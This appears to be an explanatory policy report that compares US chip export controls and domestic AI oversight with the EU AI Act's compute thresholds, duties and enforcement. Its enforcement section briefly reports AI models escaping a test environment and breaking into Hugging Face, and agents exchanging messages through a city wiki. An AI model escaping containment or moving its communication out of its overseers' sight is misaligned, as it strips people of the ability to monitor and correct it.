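# Domestic compute oversight and outward chip controls in the EU, China and the UK, compared with the United States

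## What does it mean to oversee compute at home and restrict chips abroad?

Compute means the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, as well as the chips that supply it. Domestic oversight places duties on those who develop or offer AI models in a government's own territory or market, such as notifying an authority of a very large model or testing it for dangerous abilities. Outward controls limit foreigners' access to chips, chipmaking machines, materials or know-how, usually by requiring export licences.

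The United States restricts foreign access to advanced AI chips but places few binding federal duties on companies that train large models on its own soil. Comparing it with other governments, above all the European Union, China and the United Kingdom, shows whether this asymmetry is peculiar to the United States. The UK has controlled exports of AI chips since April 2024 and the EU since 15 November 2025, though accounts of their policies often wrongly assume that neither does.

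### Chips, training runs and models

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. The developer passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats. The calculations are mostly multiplication and addition, and AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 do vast numbers of them in parallel. Developers link thousands of these chips in a data centre to train one model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained on up to 16,000 H100s.

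A finished model needs chips every time someone uses it. One answer takes far less computation than a training run, but Sastry and colleagues judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that running models already took up most AI compute. So a country that loses access to a chip loses it for both training and everyday use, whereas a rule about training runs does not affect chips used only to run finished models.

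Making such a chip involves several countries. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), lists three critical inputs: the logic wafers that do the computing, the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Design comes before all of these, and American companies lead it. They held about 69% of the world chip design market in 2024, against 17% for Taiwanese and 12% for Chinese firms, according to the Taiwanese government report *Taiwan at the Core* (2026). Three firms based in the United States, one of them German-owned, also control about 70% of the market for chip design software.

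Nvidia and most other leading chip designers leave manufacturing to specialist factories called foundries. TSMC of Taiwan took 72.3% of the world's foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, took 5.1%. Those figures cover all kinds of chips and understate TSMC's share of the newest ones, which is 90% according to the think tank MacroPolo. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. Each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

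China's strength is further upstream, in raw materials. Sastry and colleagues note that China responded to the American chip controls with its own export controls on materials that chipmakers need.

A chokepoint is a stage of chip production that one country can withhold and others cannot soon replace. It need not be the stage in shortest supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, all American, used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Memory and packaging therefore limited AI chip production that year, even though the logic wafers came from a smaller set of factories.

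### Two quantities: FLOP and TPP

Rules on training runs and rules on chips both use counts of operations, which are easy to confuse. Training rules use the total number of operations in a run, whereas chip rules use the number a chip can perform per second at most, much as the distance a car has covered differs from its top speed.

The total is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an older chip with a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

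The rate that export rules use is Total Processing Performance, or TPP. The EU's list of dual-use items (goods and know-how with both civilian and military uses), in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits. An H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of about 15,800, well over the EU's limit of 6,000. An A100, at 4,992, falls below it. The regulation mistakenly gives 300 trillion operations at 16 bits as an example that meets the limit,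 but its own formula puts that at 4,800.

The H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) lists the chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, double the figure above. That number assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic where the data contain zeros. The EU rule uses the value without sparsity, which is half as high according to a footnote in the datasheet.

To get from chips to a training run, the European Commission (2025) supplies a formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

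C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak the chips achieve. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s together perform 10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.96 × 10^18, operations per second. At that rate they reach 10^25 operations, the total above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, in 2.53 million seconds, or about 29 days.

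Utilisation is the uncertain figure in this calculation. Meta's engineers reported 38–43% for Llama 3, so 40% is a fair assumption for a large run on H100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained much smaller models on the same chip, reports 56%, which would cut the 29 days to 21. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% for a run on Nvidia's newer B300, but that chip is so much faster that training would still take less than 29 days.

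| Chip | Peak 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Utilisation | Time for 10,000 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 40% (assumed) | 93 days |
| H100 | 989 trillion | about 15,800 | 40% (assumed) | 29 days |
| B300 | 2,250 trillion | at least 36,000 | 21% (reported) | 24 days |

The EU's export limit can't substitute for its training threshold, or vice versa, because the first applies to a single chip and the second to the total compute used to train a model. Ten thousand A100s, each below the export limit, can train a model past the threshold of 10^25 operations in about three months. A single H100 exceeds the export limit but would need some 800 years to reach the training threshold.

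The two measures also treat precision differently. The Commission's guidelines count every training operation equally, whatever its bit length, and *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, recommends the same. TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. When an H100 switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, its speed doubles, so the training total grows twice as fast, but its TPP stays the same.

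A developer can also estimate total training compute without reference to chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes both methods, and the Commission accepts either, within a 30% margin of error. For many language models, the second method uses the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. One with 100 billion parameters would cross 10^25 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens.

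### How a licence works and how a threshold works

An export licence is permission that a seller must hold before exporting controlled goods. The government publishes a list of controlled items with technical limits. If a product meets a description on the list, the exporter applies to the licensing authority, which considers the buyer, the destination and the likely use before granting or refusing the licence. For sales to friendly countries, a government may issue a general export authorisation, a standing permission that replaces individual licences. The EU's list applies to transit and brokering as well as direct exports.

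Export licensing lets the authority control quantity as well as destination. BIS, the US Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports, requires applicants for advanced AI chip exports to submit a purchase order and state each item's total TPP, a measure of computing speed. It generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order. Controls can also use criteria other than speed. The American rules include performance density and what the maker designed or marketed the chip for, according to *A Growing Yard*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET also found that the wording could cover ordinary central processors, which BIS may never have meant to control.

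A training-compute threshold applies to the developer of a model. The law sets the threshold as a total number of operations, and the developer estimates its own total, often before training begins. Exceeding the threshold triggers duties such as notification, testing, incident reporting and security. No shipment passes through customs, so the regulator depends heavily on what developers report, although cloud companies that rent out the chips could confirm the amounts.

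Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. Developers can calculate compute cheaply and early, and it correlates with what a model can do. It also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small firms. But compute is a crude proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less of it, and the researcher Sara Hooker has argued that thresholds may soon be obsolete for that reason. Heim and Koessler expect this change to be gradual and would use the threshold only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself deciding which safeguards it needs. Their answer holds as long as someone runs those tests and updates the threshold. They would count only the compute used in the main training run, since in 2024 later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, while the Commission also counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data.

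A government can license chip exports without setting compute thresholds at home, or the reverse, because the two rest on different legal powers. Export licensing belongs to trade and security law, and it works only where the government has jurisdiction over the controlled goods or the technology behind them. Compute thresholds belong to product or safety law, and they work only where there are developers to regulate or a market developers want to sell in. A country with no chip industry can therefore regulate every large model on sale there, while a country with a factory vital to chip production but no large developers can license exports without regulating training.

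### Five questions for each side

The same five questions can be put to a government's domestic rules and to its outward ones.

| Question | At home | Outward |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rule binding? | Law, or a pledge or voluntary code | A legal licence requirement, or an informal request to companies |
| What triggers it? | A compute total, a type of service, an official designation | A technical limit such as TPP, a destination, a buyer or a use |
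| Whom does it reach? | Local developers only, or anyone who offers a model in the market | Exporters in the territory, or also foreign firms that use its technology |
| What penalty backs it? | Fines, or an order to withdraw the model | Fines, prosecution or loss of export rights |
| Has the authority used it? | Investigations, orders, fines, changed or withdrawn models | Refused licences, prosecutions, lost sales |

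The first four answers come mostly from legal texts. The last comes from what has happened in practice, and it can contradict the others. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models (models able to do a wide range of tasks) applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them with fines only from 2 August 2026. In the year between, a rating based only on the text would have been too high, but the absence of fines did not mean that the duties had yet to take effect.

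Export controls show the same gap. Early in 2024, Sastry and colleagues described serious doubts about how well the United States targeted and enforced its chip rules, and noted reports that China was stockpiling equipment ahead of new ones. But a later round of American controls did effectively close the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory, after Samsung had shipped an estimated seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, by Epoch AI's count.

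That effect appeared in trade figures without a court case, so a short list of penalties is weak evidence in either direction. A short list may mean that companies comply, that the authority is not looking, or that the rule covers almost nothing anyone in the country makes or sells. Telling these apart takes evidence of what companies did differently once the rule applied, such as a sale they gave up, a report they filed, or a model they held back.

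## What is the US pattern the others are compared with?

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. It has since extended the requirement to more chips, more countries and, in November 2026, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. No federal statute deals specifically with training large AI models domestically. Developers have voluntary agreements with the White House instead, and California has its own law.

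### The limit of 4,800

BIS issued the first chip rule on 7 October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a processing speed of at least 4,800, on the measure now called TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, met both conditions. Nvidia then kept selling to China by making the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links to other chips but the same speed at AI arithmetic.

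The bureau closed that gap a year later, after learning that chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The replacement, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023 and dropped the test of link speed. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a lower limit than the EU's 6,000, now needs a licence for China. So does one with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92, which stops buyers from replacing one large chip with several small, equally advanced ones.

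The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China to dozens of other countries, to make it harder to route chips to China through them. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. The US government has also pressed the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss many sales. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. A seller outside the United States has to work through four questions:

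1. Does the chip, or a computer that contains it, exceed the performance limits on the American control list?
2. Is the chip the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as a design program? If not, is the factory, or a major component of it, the direct product of such technology or software? A yes to either is enough.
3. Is the destination covered? The rule once applied only to certain countries and to companies with headquarters in some of them. It now applies worldwide.
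4. Does this particular sale need a licence? A chip that meets the first three conditions falls under US export law as if an American factory had made it, and the seller must check the destination, the buyer and the use.

Suppose a firm in Singapore designs a chip with a TPP of 10,000 using American software, TSMC makes it, and a company in Shenzhen orders it. The sale needs an American licence, even though the seller isn't American and the chip never enters the United States.

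Very few advanced chips get through on the second question. BIS considers it extremely challenging to exceed the performance limits without US technology, software and tools. The first question is harder to enforce, because a foundry may not know how fast a customer's chip will be. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. It also found that a customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another firm package it into something faster.

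In January 2025 BIS therefore began requiring foundries and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced logic chips exceed the limit, unless a designer or packager that BIS trusts is involved. In the document introducing this requirement, BIS conceded that its controls had "not entirely prevented" the diversion of chips to China.

### Licences for China from January 2026

The United States has both tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but three months later it told the company that it would license them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made a bigger change on 15 January 2026. Until then the bureau had reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant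 could show a strong reason for approval. It now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, and it often limits how fast a trained model can produce answers.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review of exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
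| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | at least 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

All four chips still need a licence. To qualify for the easier review, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

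The testing condition also brings in revenue, because chips that enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China are subject to a 25% import duty. The duty took effect on the same day and applies to chips with the specifications of the H200 and MI325X. It exempts chips for use in large American data centres and for several other domestic uses.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. BIS expected to receive about 100 more licence applications a year after the change, because exporters are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

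### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting computing time in a foreign data centre, because export law covers goods, software and technical knowledge, and the renter receives none of the chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in effect since 19 November, therefore controls what the chips are used for. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. An operator that acquired its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones also needs a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online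 shops and social media, are exempt.

"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12 million across all the chips concerned, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators must combine the TPP of data centres that are linked to work as one. About 760 H100s exceed the threshold. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule also covers customers far too small to train a leading model quickly. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

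The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for one.

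The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for low-risk sales, and would have controlled exports of some models' parameters. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The repeal removes the control on parameters but, as Morrison Foerster point out, keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

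It is too early to judge whether the November rule works. Chips have got past the older controls, and Congress is now considering the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he had not known of any diversion to China through Megaspeed.

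### The federal reporting duty and what followed it

The federal government had a training-compute threshold for about fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to report their training plans, their protections for the model's parameters and their safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

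The order required companies to report but did not let the government stop a training run or a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it.

In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The review is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

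Within weeks it was unclear how voluntary the arrangement was. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a July CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

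The White House completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

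In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. It provides for internal controls and independent audits, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, but the accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists January dates for control standards and board reviews.

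### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Congress has produced many proposals and no statute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Three bills on the most advanced models were pending in early December. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone other than the developer evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues set out how they differ:

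- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

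None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a change since June, when Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, meaning that federal law would displace state law on the same subject (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). President Trump had taken a different approach in December 2025, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and no federal statute pre-empts the AI laws of California and New York.

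California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. It uses the same compute threshold as the revoked federal order, 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 293 days to reach it, ten times as long as to reach the EU's 10^25. Developers above the threshold must publish basic information about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Fines for these larger companies reach $1 million per violation. Developers don't need the state's permission to train a model, and the state can't block one under this law.

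Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both laws apply to models offered in the state, wherever they were trained, so the laws affect every large American developer.

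Federal agencies can also use older powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. Axios reported that month that the commission had later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands are compulsory, but consumer-protection law does not require a company to report a training run or test a model before release.

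### Is the United States strict abroad and lax at home?

The case for the label rests on legal requirements. A data centre in Malaysia needs an American licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, but no federal AI statute requires an American company to tell the government when it trains a model on 100,000 of them in Texas. The one federal rule that did require a report lasted fifteen months, and its replacements are voluntary. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory standards and independent audits. Licensing chips has also been a steadier policy than regulating developers. Morrison Foerster describe the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022, under two administrations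 that disagreed about much else.

The argument against the label is based on the government's actions. Abroad, it made it possible to sell H200 chips to China, imposed a 25% duty on them, and dropped a worldwide licensing system that it had never enforced. At home, it reportedly decides who may use the newest models, which goes beyond anything in the Biden order. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise current practice by requiring approval before release. California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation without waiting for Congress.

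The label is accurate for federal law but misleading about how much control the government has. The United States has loosened chip sales to China, but its outward rules are not weak, since every H200 still needs a licence and BIS can refuse it. The state laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure and apply only from 10^26 operations. The main problem with the label is the White House reviews, because if companies cannot in practice refuse them, the United States already has something close to a licensing system for models, without published criteria or a known right of appeal. The June order gives the White House no power to stop a release, so a company that released a model over the government's objection would show whether the reviews are binding in practice.

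## What does the EU require of those who train large models?

The EU imposes binding duties of a kind that US federal law does not. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever they trained it. Providers must document these models. Those with the most capable models, which the Act identifies by training compute, must also test them, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but so far it has mostly asked questions.

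### Which models count as general-purpose?

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can do, and the European Commission's guidelines add a compute threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on those guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would reach that threshold in about seven hours.

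The 10^23 figure is only an indicator, because the rules may exclude a larger model with narrow abilities or include a smaller one with broad abilities. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI knew in July 2025 of at least 201 models above that figure and another 126 that might be.

The provider is the company that develops the model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model for download, selling online access to it or releasing an app that contains it counts as placing it on the market. Internal use also counts if the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

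A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. Ordinary fine-tuning stays far below these levels. A company that exceeds them has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

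The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

### The presumption at 10^25 operations

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. *Article 51* places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the European Commission takes to mean abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of California's threshold.

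A developer can check this before it switches on a single chip, using the rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

The result is 63% of the threshold. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The models in these two examples are roughly the sizes of two of Meta's Llama 3 models.

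| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 5 hours | Just below the general-purpose indicator |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 18 days | General-purpose |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 111 days | General-purpose, systemic risk presumed |

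The 30% margin of error that the Commission allows does not change the result in the last two rows. If the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model were 30% too low, the true total would be about 9.0 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. To exceed the threshold, its developer would have to train it on about 24 trillion tokens, or use more than half as much compute again for later fine-tuning and synthetic data.

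### Notification, objections and designation

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Providers usually know that they will meet the threshold before they do. On 10,000 H100s, the 405-billion-parameter model passes 10^25 operations on about day 29 of a 111-day run, but its developer chose the number of parameters and tokens before training began. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* therefore warns that notification may be due before training ends.

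The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification. It has to show that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider; otherwise they continue.

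The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex XIII*. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, test results and the number of users. From six months after designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of all models with systemic risk.

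Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and lets it add benchmarks. It would make either change by delegated act, a form of secondary law that doesn't require reopening the whole Act. The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. An internal Commission note had listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but had given low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

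### Duties and the Code of Practice

The duties depend on the class of model and, below the systemic-risk line, on whether the provider releases it as open source.

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
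| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | No | No | Yes |
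| Protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse | No | No | Yes |

A model qualifies as open source only if its provider publishes its parameters and architecture and lets others use, change and redistribute it without payment. Adversarial tests are attempts to make a model behave dangerously.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into specific measures. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the last applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet every duty and convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

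*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is the most prominent company that did not sign. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told others to expect more requests for information. Until August 2026, it also treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments.

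In that first year, many developers published only a sketchy summary of their training data, and some published none, as Euractiv reported in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The summary is among the easiest duties for an outsider to check, so the gaps cast some doubt on how well companies were meeting the duties that are harder to check.

### Enforcement since August 2026

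The Commission enforces the model rules itself through its AI Office. This avoids the uneven enforcement that has slowed EU privacy law, which relies on authorities in 27 countries. The AI Office has four main powers:

- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code.
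- Under Article 93 it can require a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
- Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion. A provider can also be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Christoph puts the maximum for such failures at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets it at 3%, the same as for other breaches.

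The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". It expects these talks to intensify and plans to use formal powers where they fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. If a provider offers commitments during a formal dialogue under Article 93, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter without a fine.

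Staffing may limit how much of this the AI Office can do. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and says even fewer outsiders are qualified to evaluate such models. The research organisation Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, in addition to the Scientific Panel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may know about problems that a small staff would miss.

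The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the extra questions covered protection against theft of the model, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said that some leading developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

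The AI Office soon faced harder cases after a series of security incidents. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. In early September OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz to exchange messages.

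The Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it did so. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and KIberblick cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the public confirmation. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

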